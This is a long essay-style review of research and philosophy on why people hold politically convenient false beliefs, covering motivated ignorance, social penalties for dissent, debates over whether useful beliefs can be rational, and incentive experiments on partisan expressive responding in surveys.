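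Williams suggests looking for beliefs that are specific to a group, widely advertised, most common among people with the most to gain from seeming loyal, and oddly disconnected from behavior. One of his examples is Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory linking senior Democrats to human trafficking in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Tens of thousands of people endorsed it, but apparently only one went to check or called the police, and most of the others did no more than leave one-star reviews. Their inaction suggests that the belief was not guiding their behavior in the usual way, but it is also what one would expect if most of them did not believe the story.

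### Knowledge that costs too much to have

Anyone who benefits from a belief has a reason not to find out that it is false. *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics* (Williams, 2020) uses the term "motivated ignorance" for avoiding knowledge because one expects to be worse off with it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV, for instance, refuse free, accurate and anonymous tests because they want to avoid the result. This differs from the rational ignorance that Downs described, which comes from the time, effort or money needed to acquire knowledge.

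Someone who merely lacks information should be glad to have it when it is freely available, as Caplan argued, but a voter who is protecting a belief will avoid even a good one-page summary of the climate evidence, or read it looking for mistakes. Williams cites evidence that political partisans will pay to avoid the other side's views, which the time and effort of learning cannot explain. Such motivated ignorance could also explain why many misinformed voters follow politics closely.

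The motive for staying ignorant can be personal or social. A woman may ignore signs of her husband's affair because she would feel she had to leave him if she knew. A union leader may avoid polling her members about a pay offer to keep management unsure how aggrieved they are. The union leader's choice is deliberate, but Williams thinks motivated ignorance in politics is typically unconscious. He also distinguishes partisans who want to show off their loyalty from those who only want to avoid condemnation. The second group may not need the false belief if having no opinion would be enough to avoid condemnation.

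Williams holds that motivated ignorance is instrumentally rational only if it responds well enough to the person's interests, given her evidence about what she stands to gain and lose from it. So it matters whether people judge accurately what they would lose by dissenting.

### Comfort and social reward

Caplan sees the benefit of a false belief as mainly comfort, which his nationalist could enjoy alone. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* describes a long tradition in philosophy, psychoanalysis and psychology that also explains irrational beliefs by what happens in the believer's mind. Kahan and Williams think the benefit comes largely from how other people respond.

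These accounts lead to different predictions. If comfort is the main benefit, people should prefer pleasant beliefs and keep them when they move to a town with different politics. If the benefit is social, people should accept unpleasant beliefs that their friends share, and they should be more biased about opinions that others can observe. Many people believe global warming will be catastrophic, which is not a comforting belief, although they may simply be following the evidence. The satisfaction of belonging falls between the two accounts, because the believer feels it privately but her group determines which beliefs produce it. Williams accepts that personal and social motives often occur together and are hard to separate. For example, the partisans who paid to avoid opposing views may have feared their friends' disapproval or just found the views unpleasant.

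People may also keep a belief because changing it takes effort. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models a person who weighs how useful a belief seems against the mental work of adopting it. The paper measures that work by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For someone who is 90% sure of a claim, the divergence is about 0.04 for a drop to 80% and about 0.51 for a drop to 50%. The second drop is four times as large but takes more than ten times as much work. In this model, a person can resist strong evidence even if nobody else knows or cares what she believes.

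### What happens to people who dissent

Evidence on whether groups penalize members who reject their factual claims is fairly limited. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, followed interactions between 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Users who shared fake news distanced themselves from those who did not, according to Florida Tech's *Fake News*, a summary of the research. This looks like a penalty for not going along with the group's false claims, though two users may also drift apart because their interests differ. The data also cover only what people shared, not what they believed. Lawson and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized* (2023), raised the question of whether social pressure makes people believe falsehoods or only share them.

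Whether people disapprove of a fellow partisan for taking an opposing view seriously can depend on who holds that view. In experiments by Hussein and Wheeler, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, participants disapproved of members of their own party who engaged with opposing views held by someone from the other party. They tended to admire the same openness when the person with those views belonged to their own party. Participants seem to have objected more to dealing with the other side than to considering its ideas.

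The most detailed measurements concern policy positions. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) asked some American partisans how members of their own party would react to them for moving away from the party's view on abortion, immigration or gun control. They asked other partisans how they would react to a fellow member who did so. The table gives average answers from three of the studies, on a scale from 1 (no penalty) to 7 (a severe penalty).

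| Study | Change of mind | Penalty expected | Penalty reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, surveyed separately | Adopting the other party's position | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| 278 people, in pairs | Agreeing slightly less with their own party | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| 494 people, surveyed separately | Agreeing less after writing an essay for the other side | 3.61 | 2.74 |

In the second study, the members of each pair chatted for five minutes, and then the researchers falsely told one of them that the other's support for their party's position had slipped by one point on a seven-point scale. In 79% of pairs, the supposed dissenter expected a worse reaction than the partner reported. The researchers also told participants that they would work together on a task for a small bonus. About 19% of the dissenters expected their partner to ask for someone else, but only 8% of partners did. In the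 third study, the dissenters really had changed their minds, at least a little, and they overestimated the penalty too.

Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, the gap between expected and reported penalties averaged 0.87 standard deviations, which is large. Spelman and colleagues attribute it partly to people overestimating how disloyal they look. Asking dissenters to think about their past loyalty to the group narrowed the gap but did not close it.

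These figures are better evidence that dissenters misjudged the penalty than of its size. In the first two studies, nobody rated a partner who had not wavered, so some of the reported coolness may be how people feel about any stranger. The written comments are more informative. Coders scored them from -3 (a very negative effect on the relationship) to +3 (a very positive one), and the partners' comments averaged zero, while the dissenters had predicted -0.83.

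Friends and family might react differently from strangers, since they have more power to hurt a dissenter but also more evidence of her loyalty. Rejecting a group's factual claims could provoke more anger than disagreeing with its policies. Kiowa County Press' *The false and the furious* describes four studies with more than 2,000 American adults, in which people reported being more upset by beliefs they considered incorrect than by those they considered just different. According to the research reviewed in *Redefining Loyalty*, groups are more likely to reject dissenters when the group feels insecure or when the dissent looks selfish.

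### Does conforming still pay?

People who overestimate the penalties for dissent gain less by conforming than they think, but they may still gain. In the earlier invented example, the homeowner faced an expected loss of $50 from disagreeing with her friends about trade and a tenth of a cent from a mistaken vote. Suppose the real chance of losing a friend is a tenth of what she thought, so that her expected loss from disagreeing is $5. That is still 5,000 times her expected loss from a mistaken vote, so if she cares only about herself, she is better off conforming.

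The answer changes if she cares even a little about strangers. If she gives other citizens' interests the small weight Somin did, a mistaken vote could cost her $30 by her own values. She would conform to avoid a loss she thinks is $50, but she would really be giving up $30 to save $5.

Overestimating the penalties might still be a good habit. Spelman and colleagues suggest that people evolved to err on the side of caution because exclusion from the group could once be fatal. A person loses a little each time they are too cautious, but may lose the whole group by being too bold. The habit helps only if severe penalties sometimes occur, and brief encounters between strangers cannot show how often that happens among people who depend on one another.

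Even an exaggerated fear of penalties can make people conform, but it may change what they say rather than what they believe. Spelman and colleagues surveyed 131 partisans who had moved away from their party's view on some topic in the previous year. Those who expected harsher reactions were somewhat more likely to say they had begun censoring themselves on that topic, though the correlation was weak (about 0.22). Hyland and Albarracin point out that such silence can reinforce itself, because a group looks unanimous when its dissenters say nothing, which makes dissent seem even riskier.

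## Can a belief be rational because it pays?

Suppose the homeowner's friends doubt that humans are warming the planet, and that sharing their doubt makes her life better. Philosophers disagree about whether this benefit could make her doubt rational. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something, while pragmatists hold that benefits can be reasons too. The dispute goes back at least to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people can have good reason to believe in God even if the evidence does not justify it, because they have so much to gain if God exists.

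### Evidence and benefits

Paulson discusses a woman with a disease that few patients survive, whose chances will improve a good deal if she believes she will recover. Her evidence suggests she won't. A pragmatist can say she still has a good reason to believe she will. An evidentialist can answer that she has a good reason only to want the belief, or to do things that might produce it, such as avoiding the survival statistics. Other philosophers think beliefs have to meet two standards, evidence and benefit, with no common scale for weighing them. On that view, her belief is rational by one standard and irrational by the other, and there may be no further fact about which standard takes priority.

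Paulson reads Caplan as a thoroughgoing pragmatist. On this reading, following the evidence wherever it leads is just what practical rationality would recommend to someone who cared only about having true beliefs. Most people also care about other things, so they do better to give up some accuracy when doing so does them little harm. Somin similarly calls biased political thinking "perfectly rational" for people who seek enjoyment rather than truth. If this is right, the irrationality in "rational irrationality" is not really a failing, because the voter is practically rational and no other standard matters.

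### Kelly's objection

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that people have reason to follow the evidence only because doing so serves their goals. Part of its appeal is that it requires nothing mysterious, since scientists can study what is useful to people. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued against it in a 2003 paper, using cases of people who have evidence about things they have no wish to know. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a version of one of these cases. Max has missed the last episode of his favorite television series and plans to watch it tonight. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it says that a character dies. Max badly wanted not to know, but he now has a strong reason to believe it. Believing it does not seem to serve any of his goals, so the reason does not seem to be instrumental. Kelly considered whether such reasons might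 be explained by a general goal that people share, such as believing the truth, but he argued that people typically have no such goal.

If Kelly is right, the homeowner has a reason to accept the climate evidence she comes across, even if accepting it only causes her trouble. Her friends' approval does not cancel that reason, any more than Max's wish for a surprise cancels his.

Instrumentalists have mostly replied by looking for a goal that is present in every case. Some say that any fact might prove useful, since even knowing the state beverage of Delaware could win someone a million dollars on a quiz show. Others say that people who ignore evidence when little is at stake may become unable to follow it when a lot is. Willoughby doubts that following the evidence is useful in every possible case and argues that it doesn't have to be, comparing it to being healthy. Health helps people build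 careers, find partners and dunk basketballs, so a person has reason to exercise even on a day when she doesn't care about her health. Following the evidence helps with nearly everything in the same way. It serves plenty of an ordinary Max's goals. For example, if he refused to believe a colleague, the colleague would feel insulted and might respect him less.

One could instead imagine that Max's only goal in life is to believe that the character survives. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no reason to believe his colleague, and suggests that philosophers think otherwise because they are applying a rule of thumb that works for almost everyone but not for this Max. This explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that people's judgments about someone so unusual are reliable.

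The reply is less help with political belief, because Willoughby concedes that people can ignore the evidence about politics, religion and public scandals with little apparent penalty. If the reasons to follow the evidence come from its usefulness, they are weak in the cases that interest Caplan and Kahan. The remaining reason is mostly that following the evidence is a good habit. Suppose that careless thinking about politics makes the homeowner slightly more careless in general, and adds one chance in a thousand that she will make a $1,000 mistake about insurance. The expected cost is $1. That is a thousand times the tenth of a cent she risked by casting a mistaken vote on trade, but far less than the $50 she expected to lose by disagreeing with her friends. Caplan would probably put the cost of the careless habit at nearly zero, since he thinks people raise their standards when a mistake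 would be expensive.

### Choosing what to believe

Even if benefits can be reasons for belief, people have trouble believing something because of them. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines an offer of a billion dollars to anyone who comes to believe that the earth is flat, with a machine to check that the belief is sincere. Most people could not make themselves believe it, however much they wanted the money. Philosophers call this the problem of control, and it counts against any theory on which voters simply pick the beliefs that suit them.

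One response separates belief from acceptance, a distinction that comes up in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of a book by the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Believing something involves feeling that it is true, and people do not directly control their feelings. Accepting something means being willing to treat it as true when reasoning, which people can decide to do. So the homeowner could decide to reason as if warming were natural when she is with her friends. But acceptance without belief is close to pretending, and if that is hard to keep up among close friends, it will not bring her all the benefits of sincere belief.

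She could also work on her beliefs indirectly. Pascal advised people who wanted faith to behave as believers do and let the faith follow. Kelly, in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, asks how to judge the beliefs that such projects produce. The homeowner might subscribe to a newspaper that is skeptical of climate science. Subscribing is an action, so it can be a good means to her ends. The articles would also give her some evidence, though one-sided. But as long as she remembers why she chose the newspaper, she has a reason to discount what she reads, so the plan works best if she forgets why she chose it.

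Caplan's answer requires less control than either of these methods, because people need only relax their standards. He compares this to driving a car, which experienced drivers do without reciting the steps. A voter who cannot decide to believe that tariffs make the country richer can still stop looking into the matter once she likes the answer. Caplan also quotes a passage from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on "doublethink", the practice of knowingly deceiving oneself and then forgetting having done it. Paulson takes this as a sign that Caplan thinks deliberate self-deception is possible, though Caplan says his case does not depend on it.

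On Kahan's account, the process is unconscious. Joshi describes Susan, a climate skeptic who never chose her view to fit in and thinks the evidence supports it. This can happen only where the evidence is complicated enough to allow it. A person who thinks Theresa May was the British prime minister in 2000 will change his mind after a quick search, but someone who favors the worse of two economic policies may never come across a fact that settles the question.

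### The person, the belief or the process?

An unconscious process avoids the problem of control, but then it is less clear what "rational" describes. The belief itself is hardly rational if evidence is the standard and the evidence is against it. A pragmatist would judge the belief differently, but Kahan does not need the pragmatist's standard, because he can grant that the belief is inaccurate and defend the way of thinking that produced it.

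A process can be good for a person without being rational, as a fever is when it helps the body fight an infection. Williams requires motivated ignorance to respond well to a person's interests given her evidence about them, which is a reasonable way to distinguish rational processes from merely beneficial ones. A fever does not depend on what the patient has learned about her interests, but a habit of siding with friends might weaken as a person learns that they tolerate dissent. The experiments by Spelman and colleagues suggest that people learn this imperfectly, since they expect harsher penalties than others say they would impose. So the process may be only roughly instrumentally rational.

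The homeowner may have been sensible to spend her evenings on something other than climate science, but that gives her no grounds for confidence about the science. Someone who skips the research because it isn't worth the trouble should be unsure of the answer, a point Caplan himself made in criticizing rational ignorance. To call her confident belief rational, he has to count the benefit of holding it as part of its justification, which Paulson argues it cannot be.

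### The toxin puzzle

Paulson's argument relies on a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire shows a woman a toxin that would make her sick for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfect mind-reading machine will check her intention. If she passes, the money will reach her account before she is due to drink, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

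She would gladly be sick for a day for $1 million, so she has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon she will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make her sick. Since she knows tonight that she will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to.

Some philosophers think she can form the intention, because if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it becomes rational to drink it. One argument for this treats her intention as a promise to herself, and another, from David Gauthier, appeals to her self-interest. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that both arguments fail.

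Paulson uses a simpler version by Pamela Hieronymi, in which a scientist offers $100 to anyone who intends to jump out of a third-story window. The jump is not worth $100, but merely intending to jump would do no harm. Hieronymi attributes to Niko Kolodny one explanation of why the intention would still be irrational, which is that people usually do what they intend, so the intention is dangerous. This explanation would not count against Caplan's theory, because a voter's belief in a bad policy is hardly ever dangerous to her when her vote is so unlikely to decide the election.

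Paulson thinks this explanation misses the point because it has people predict their own actions, as they would a machine's, rather than decide them. Someone who intends to jump has already decided to jump, and that decision is foolish even if something then stops them. So the only good reasons for intending to jump are reasons for jumping, and the $100 is not one of them.

Paulson applies the same reasoning to beliefs about policy. Someone who believes that cutting welfare is best, all things considered, has taken a stand for cutting it. If the cuts would hurt her, she has committed herself to something against her own interests, and the pleasure of feeling like a rugged individualist does not justify that commitment any more than $100 justifies an intention to jump. The sick woman's case differs because her belief that she will recover is not about what anyone should do.

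Caplan can answer that the voter does not know the policy is bad, whereas everyone knows what happens to people who jump out of windows. Paulson replies that Caplan explains the voter's behavior as rational for her. If it is, then a perfectly rational person with the same preferences should be able to believe in the policy while knowing that it is harmful, which Paulson finds incoherent. Paulson would rather say that voters sensibly save themselves the trouble of research and hold mistaken beliefs as an unfortunate byproduct.

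Paulson's argument seems stronger against some political beliefs than others. It concerns beliefs about which policy is best, but Kahan's main examples are beliefs about facts. The homeowner's belief about the cause of global warming is a belief about the physical world, like the sick woman's belief about her recovery. The homeowner could hold it without having decided what the government should do. Combined with her values, it may push her toward a policy, but the belief itself doesn't include the commitment that Paulson objects to.

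### A reply to Paulson

A defense of Caplan published in 2025 accepts Paulson's verdicts about the window and the disease, but argues that voting is more like the disease, partly because voters cannot enact policies. If the scientist offered $100 for believing that it would be best to jump from the window of a spaceship on the moon, the belief would hardly commit anyone to jumping. Similarly, a North Korean may avoid prison by sincerely believing what the ruling party says about policy, but has no influence over what the government does. Paulson's argument seems to imply that this person's belief is irrational in the same way as the intention to jump, which is hard to accept.

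Paulson could answer that democracy is different because citizens vote. But a vote gives a belief only some chance of affecting policy. If any chance is enough, a North Korean who writes down a policy idea and shreds the paper is also committed, since someone might conceivably piece it together and show it to the country's leader. If the chance has to be reasonably large, a voter in a national election isn't committed either. Paulson could instead say that the North Korean has excellent reasons to want the belief but no good reason for the belief itself. That position is consistent, but it is close to evidentialism and would be awkward for Paulson, who allows that the sick woman's belief is practically rational.

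The defense also considers how people arrive at their beliefs. People know without study that jumping is harmful, so a person who believed in jumping would be contradicting what she already knew. Economic policy is different because the wrong answer often looks right. It seems obvious that shutting out foreign goods protects jobs, and it takes some economics to see what is wrong with the idea. A voter who stops at the obvious answer does not contradict anything she knows. The defense draws on Herbert Simon, who argued that a useful standard of rationality must account for people's limited time, information and ability to calculate. By that standard, a rational person would sometimes leave an appealing belief unexamined, and what she would think if she knew everything is irrelevant.

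This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it gives up some of what made Caplan's theory distinctive. A voter who accepts the obvious answer to save effort is much like the voter Paulson describes, whose false belief is a byproduct of sensible economizing. Saving effort also cannot explain why people get angry at free information, or why some partisans pay to avoid it. Caplan introduced the idea of rational irrationality to explain these voters, who come closer to resisting something they half suspect is true.

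### A reason to be less sure

Joshi argues that if the homeowner comes to suspect that she holds her view of global warming because her friends reward it, she should become less confident in it. The argument applies to what Joshi calls creedal beliefs, which bind a community together and meet three conditions: being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people scrutinize what she believes, and the evidence is too complex for anyone to check easily. Under these conditions, rewards and penalties can shape a belief whether or not it is true.

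An accidental cause is not enough to discredit a belief. Someone waiting in a café for a late friend may pick up a book on medieval history and learn about a city's economy. She would not have learned it if the friend had been on time, but if the book is reliable, she has no reason to doubt it. A socially rewarded belief is more troubling because its cause has little to do with whether it is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed something like this in his own case. Oxford graduates like him tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard graduates tended to reject, though both groups had access to much the same arguments.

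The homeowner can't tell by introspection whether she is in this position, because biased reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning. Joshi compares her to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's judgment without making it seem impaired, so a pilot who knows the altitude should follow a procedure settled beforehand rather than trust how clear-headed they feel. The three conditions are meant to be used like an altimeter, to identify when her reasoning may be biased even if it feels sound.

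In Joshi's view, if the influence is real, the homeowner's belief was never justified, even before she learned about the influence. The more likely she thinks it is that the influence distorted her reasoning, the more she should lower her confidence. Suppose she is 95% sure of her view, but thinks there is an even chance that she has read the evidence unfairly and that a fair reading would support only 60% confidence. She should then be about 78% sure, halfway between the two.

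Joshi limits the argument so that it does not undermine every belief. It does not apply to the belief that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, which anyone can check, or the belief that antibiotics treat a bacterial infection, which a patient has good reason to get right. The belief that humans built the Egyptian pyramids is a harder case, because people would think it odd to deny it and most of them would not be harmed by being wrong. But someone who said that aliens built them would be met with amusement rather than anger, and historians of Egypt can work without pressure from rival political camps. The argument also depends on where a person lives. Atheism may carry a social penalty in a devout village but none for a young professional in New York. Nor does the argument support simply believing the opposite of what one's friends believe. A contrarian avoids this particular objection, but may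 have equally bad reasons for his beliefs.

The three conditions apply to people who accept the evidence on climate change as well as to people who reject it. A woman in a liberal neighborhood loses almost nothing by being wrong about warming, has friends who care what she thinks, and cannot check the climate models herself. It would be strange if she had to become much less sure of something the evidence strongly supports. Joshi allows that people can gain knowledge by trusting the right experts, which suggests how she might keep most of her confidence. If she would trust climate scientists even among friends who did not, her belief does not depend on her friends. Group pressure could have shaped a belief that meets the three conditions, but meeting them does not establish that it did.

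### Can a useful belief wrong other people?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe. He talks himself out of his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. The belief served the owner well, which makes his conduct look worse.

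Unlike the shipowner's mistake, a voter's mistake will probably change nothing, but a small chance of harming a great many people can still be serious. In the earlier invented example of a close race, a mistaken vote does other people about $30,000 of expected harm. The voter may be taking that risk with their welfare to avoid an expected loss of $50 in friendship. Many people would think it wrong to impose a risk of that size on others for so little.

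This reasoning fails where one party is certain to win, since Susan's vote then has almost no chance of mattering. Joshi mentions another argument that does not depend on the odds. By voting for politicians who promote harmful policies, Susan takes part in a collective harm, and she may be complicit in it even if it would have happened without her. Not everyone accepts that a person can share the blame for a harm she could not have prevented. The case is simpler when a belief harms particular people directly. Those who endorsed the Pizzagate story and left one-star reviews were accusing innocent people of a terrible crime, which was harmful whether or not it affected an election.

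Susan has a partial excuse that the shipowner lacks. He had doubts and stifled them, while she has never noticed that her friends influence what she believes about the climate. Her excuse weakens if she learns how such influence works, sees that her own belief fits the pattern, and still does not look at the evidence again before she votes.

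## Do people believe these claims or only say them?

Suppose a pollster asks the homeowner whether humans are warming the planet, and she says no. She may believe it, or she may suspect that the answer is yes and say no because that is her side's answer, much as a fan insists that a losing team is the best in the league. Political scientists call the second case expressive responding, which means showing support for a side by giving a survey answer one does not believe.

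Most of the evidence that partisans disagree about facts comes from surveys, so it matters whether the homeowner believes her answer or is only pretending to. If she is pretending, her friends' approval rewards what she says, and the argument that a group's belief can serve a person better than an accurate one is about speech instead of belief. She would have no false belief for philosophers to call rational or irrational, although they might call her dishonest. Giving her more evidence would not help, because she already knows the right answer and lacks only a reason to say it.

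### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can test whether people believe these claims by offering them money for correct answers. Someone who gives her party's answer without believing it should switch to the answer she thinks is true once the payment is worth more to her than the pleasure of cheering for her party. Someone who sincerely believes her party's answer will keep giving it, because she expects to be paid for it.

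In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2015, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether rewarding correct answers narrows the gap between the parties. During the 2008 presidential campaign, they surveyed 419 Democrats and Republicans online about politically charged facts, such as how casualties in Iraq had changed over the past year, and allowed 20 seconds for each answer. For about half of the participants, each correct answer earned an entry, worth about 17 cents, in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers scored answers from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the average gap was 0.118 without the reward and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%.

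Bullock and colleagues used a simple model to show that the remaining gap was not necessarily sincere. In the model, the value of giving an answer is (1 + *I*) × *p* + *c*, where *I* is the payment for a correct answer, *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and *c* is the pleasure of cheering, which she gets only from her party's answer. Suppose a Republican is choosing between two answers, *c* is 0.5, and she thinks her party's answer has a 30% chance of being right. Without payment, her party's answer is worth 0.8 to her and the other answer 0.7, so she cheers. With a payment of 1, the values become 1.1 and 1.4, and she switches. But if she has no idea which answer is right, she sees each as having a 50% chance, and no payment for a correct answer, however large, gives her a reason to stop cheering.

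For this reason, the second experiment also paid some participants for admitting they didn't know an answer. It involved 795 partisans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The gap between the parties was 0.145 among participants who received a flat fee. It was 60% smaller (0.058) among those who earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and 80% smaller (0.028) among those who could also earn a fifth to a third of that amount by choosing "don't know". In the published version, Bullock and colleagues (2015) concluded that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

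The 80% figure is probably too high. People chose "don't know" 48% of the time when they were paid for it, and the researchers gave that answer the same score for both parties, so every "don't know" narrowed the gap. But a person can decline to bet on an exact figure and still hold a partisan belief. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 33 cents. A Democrat who is sure that unemployment rose under George W. Bush, but unsure by how much, might give her best guess a 30% chance of being right and so take the 33 cents. Cases like hers cannot explain all of the "don't know" answers. People chose that option almost as often when it paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, so many of them apparently had very little idea.

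Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, reached similar conclusions with nationally representative samples. In surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked for figures such as the unemployment rate and the share of Americans without health insurance. They measured bias as the percentage of errors that made a person's own party look good minus the percentage that made it look bad. Bias was 11.5 points among unpaid people and 6.1 points among those who received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In the second survey, another group was unpaid but saw an on-screen request to answer as accurately as they could. The request worked about as well as payment, reducing bias by 6.6 points compared with 6.1. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to increase bias and weaken the effects of both the request and the payment, although the weakening was not statistically significant.

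### Lying or thinking harder?

These experiments show that people will give less partisan answers for a small reward, but not that anyone was lying without one. In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reanalyzes two decades of such studies and distinguishes deliberate misreporting from what political scientists call congenial inference. Most people don't know the unemployment rate offhand, so they have to work out an answer when a pollster asks. A Republican who thinks that a Democratic president is doing a bad job may infer that unemployment must be high. If she has a reason to be accurate, she may also remember that her neighbors have all found work and give a different answer, though both answers are sincere.

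The clearest evidence of lying comes from questions whose answers people can see or already know. As Graham recounts, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was larger. Trump had claimed that his was, but the photographs plainly showed that Obama's was. About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph of the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Another study asked registered voters in Florida how they voted and checked their answers against official records. After Republican politicians had attacked voting by mail, many Republicans who usually voted by mail said that they usually voted in person.

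So some partisans say things they know are false, even to a stranger running a survey. But about 85% of the Republicans who saw the photographs did not choose the smaller crowd. And on most political questions, respondents cannot see the answer as they could here, so there is much more room for sincere error.

### Headlines and unfamiliar findings

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) applied the method to news in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, participants judged whether political headlines were accurate, and some could earn up to $1 in total for being right. In the first experiment, payment reduced partisan bias by 31%. Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other party, which people accepted 38% of the time without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no clear effect on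 how often they accepted false headlines that suited their own party. If people had mostly recognized their side's falsehoods and endorsed them for fun, one would expect payment to reduce that acceptance. Instead, they seem to have been withholding belief, or at least assent, from true headlines that suited the other party.

Their second experiment added a social motive. Some participants were paid for identifying headlines that members of their own party would like, and others were paid both for that and for accuracy. Participants paid only for accuracy distinguished true headlines from false ones better than unpaid participants did. For participants paid for both, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Thinking about what allies would like may therefore interfere with judging what is true, even for people with a reason to do both.

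The most direct challenge to the idea that partisans are pretending is *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024). Stein and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found so much insincerity because those experiments used claims people had already heard about. People can give the true answer for money only if they have some idea what it is. The researchers took 20 politically sensitive findings published in academic journals, all findings that few people outside the field would know, summarized each in about the length of a tweet, and reversed half of them to make them false. Across three studies, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which were true.

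The first study had 350 participants from Mechanical Turk. Half received a flat fee, and the other half also gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Payment reduced the partisan difference by 34%. The second study, with 402 people from another recruitment platform, raised the gain and the loss to $1.50, so a correct judgment left a person $3 better off than a wrong one. The partisan difference fell by only 22%. Most of the difference therefore remained in both studies. Even at the higher stakes, participants accepted 64% of the true findings that suited their politics but only 39% of those that did not. Their remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20, or 57% of their bonus.

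These people might still have been guessing and using their politics to break ties, as the model by Bullock and colleagues would allow. The third study, with 592 participants, tested this by letting people call a claim false without risking money. In the strictest version, they gained 50 cents for correctly calling a claim true and lost $1.50 for wrongly calling it true. Calling a claim true was a good bet only for someone more than 75% sure of it, since the expected gain and loss are equal at 75% (0.75 × $0.50 = 0.25 × $1.50). People who were guessing should have stopped accepting claims from their own side, but these payments reduced partisan bias by only 39% for true claims and 44% for false ones. Stein and colleagues concluded that many participants were confident in their judgments. That seems right if participants understood the odds, though some may not have.

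Stein and colleagues tested whether people's judgments about findings new to them lean toward their own side, and they clearly do. This design makes a high rate of sincerity likely, because people cannot conceal an answer they have never known. How often people misreport facts they do know is a separate question. Although the findings were new to the participants, their general views were not. Someone who already thinks that immigrants commit more crime will probably doubt a study that suggests otherwise, whether or not loyalty has anything to do with it. The participants were also not representative of Americans, and some may have reported what they expected social scientists to think. If so, their own beliefs would have been even further apart than their answers.

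### How much of the gap is pretense?

The table shows how much payment reduced partisan gaps in these experiments and in one from 2025. The researchers measured the gaps in different ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Subject | Reward for a correct answer | Reduction in the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | Political and economic facts | About 17 cents | 55% |
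| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | Political and economic facts | 10 cents to $1 | 60% |
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | Economic statistics | $1 or $2 | 47% |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | News headlines | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
| Stein and colleagues, first study | Unfamiliar research findings | 10 cents | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, second study | Unfamiliar research findings | $1.50 | 22% |
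| Graham's 2025 experiment | Economic statistics not yet released | $2 | 14%, not statistically significant |

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Matthew Graham of whether partisans believe what they say about the economy. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. The change suited each side so well that it looked like cheering rather than belief. Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look them up. Republicans' forecasts were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without payment for accuracy and 0.38 with it. People who could earn money took longer and searched for more information, but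 they gave much the same reasons and forecasts as those who could not. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine. The question is not settled, because a large survey experiment that ran before and after the same election found that incentives reduced the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by roughly 70%.

Graham's reanalysis covers 44 American studies from 25 articles and includes methods other than payment, such as asking people to answer honestly. On average, Democrats and Republicans differed by 19% of the answer scale, and the treatments reduced this gap by about a quarter, to 14%. Payment alone reduced it by about a third. The parties also agreed more than one might expect. Researchers chose most of the 242 questions because they expected partisan bias, yet the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81.

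A quarter may be too low, since some of the treatments were probably too weak to stop all the cheering. It may also be too high as a measure of lying, since it includes people whom payment made think harder. Graham tested a prediction that follows from both explanations, deliberate misreporting and congenial inference. Strong partisans and educated people should respond more to the treatments, because they have stronger motives and know better which answers favor their party. They did not, which counts somewhat against both explanations and does not help to choose between them. (Prior and colleagues did find larger effects among people who knew more about politics.)

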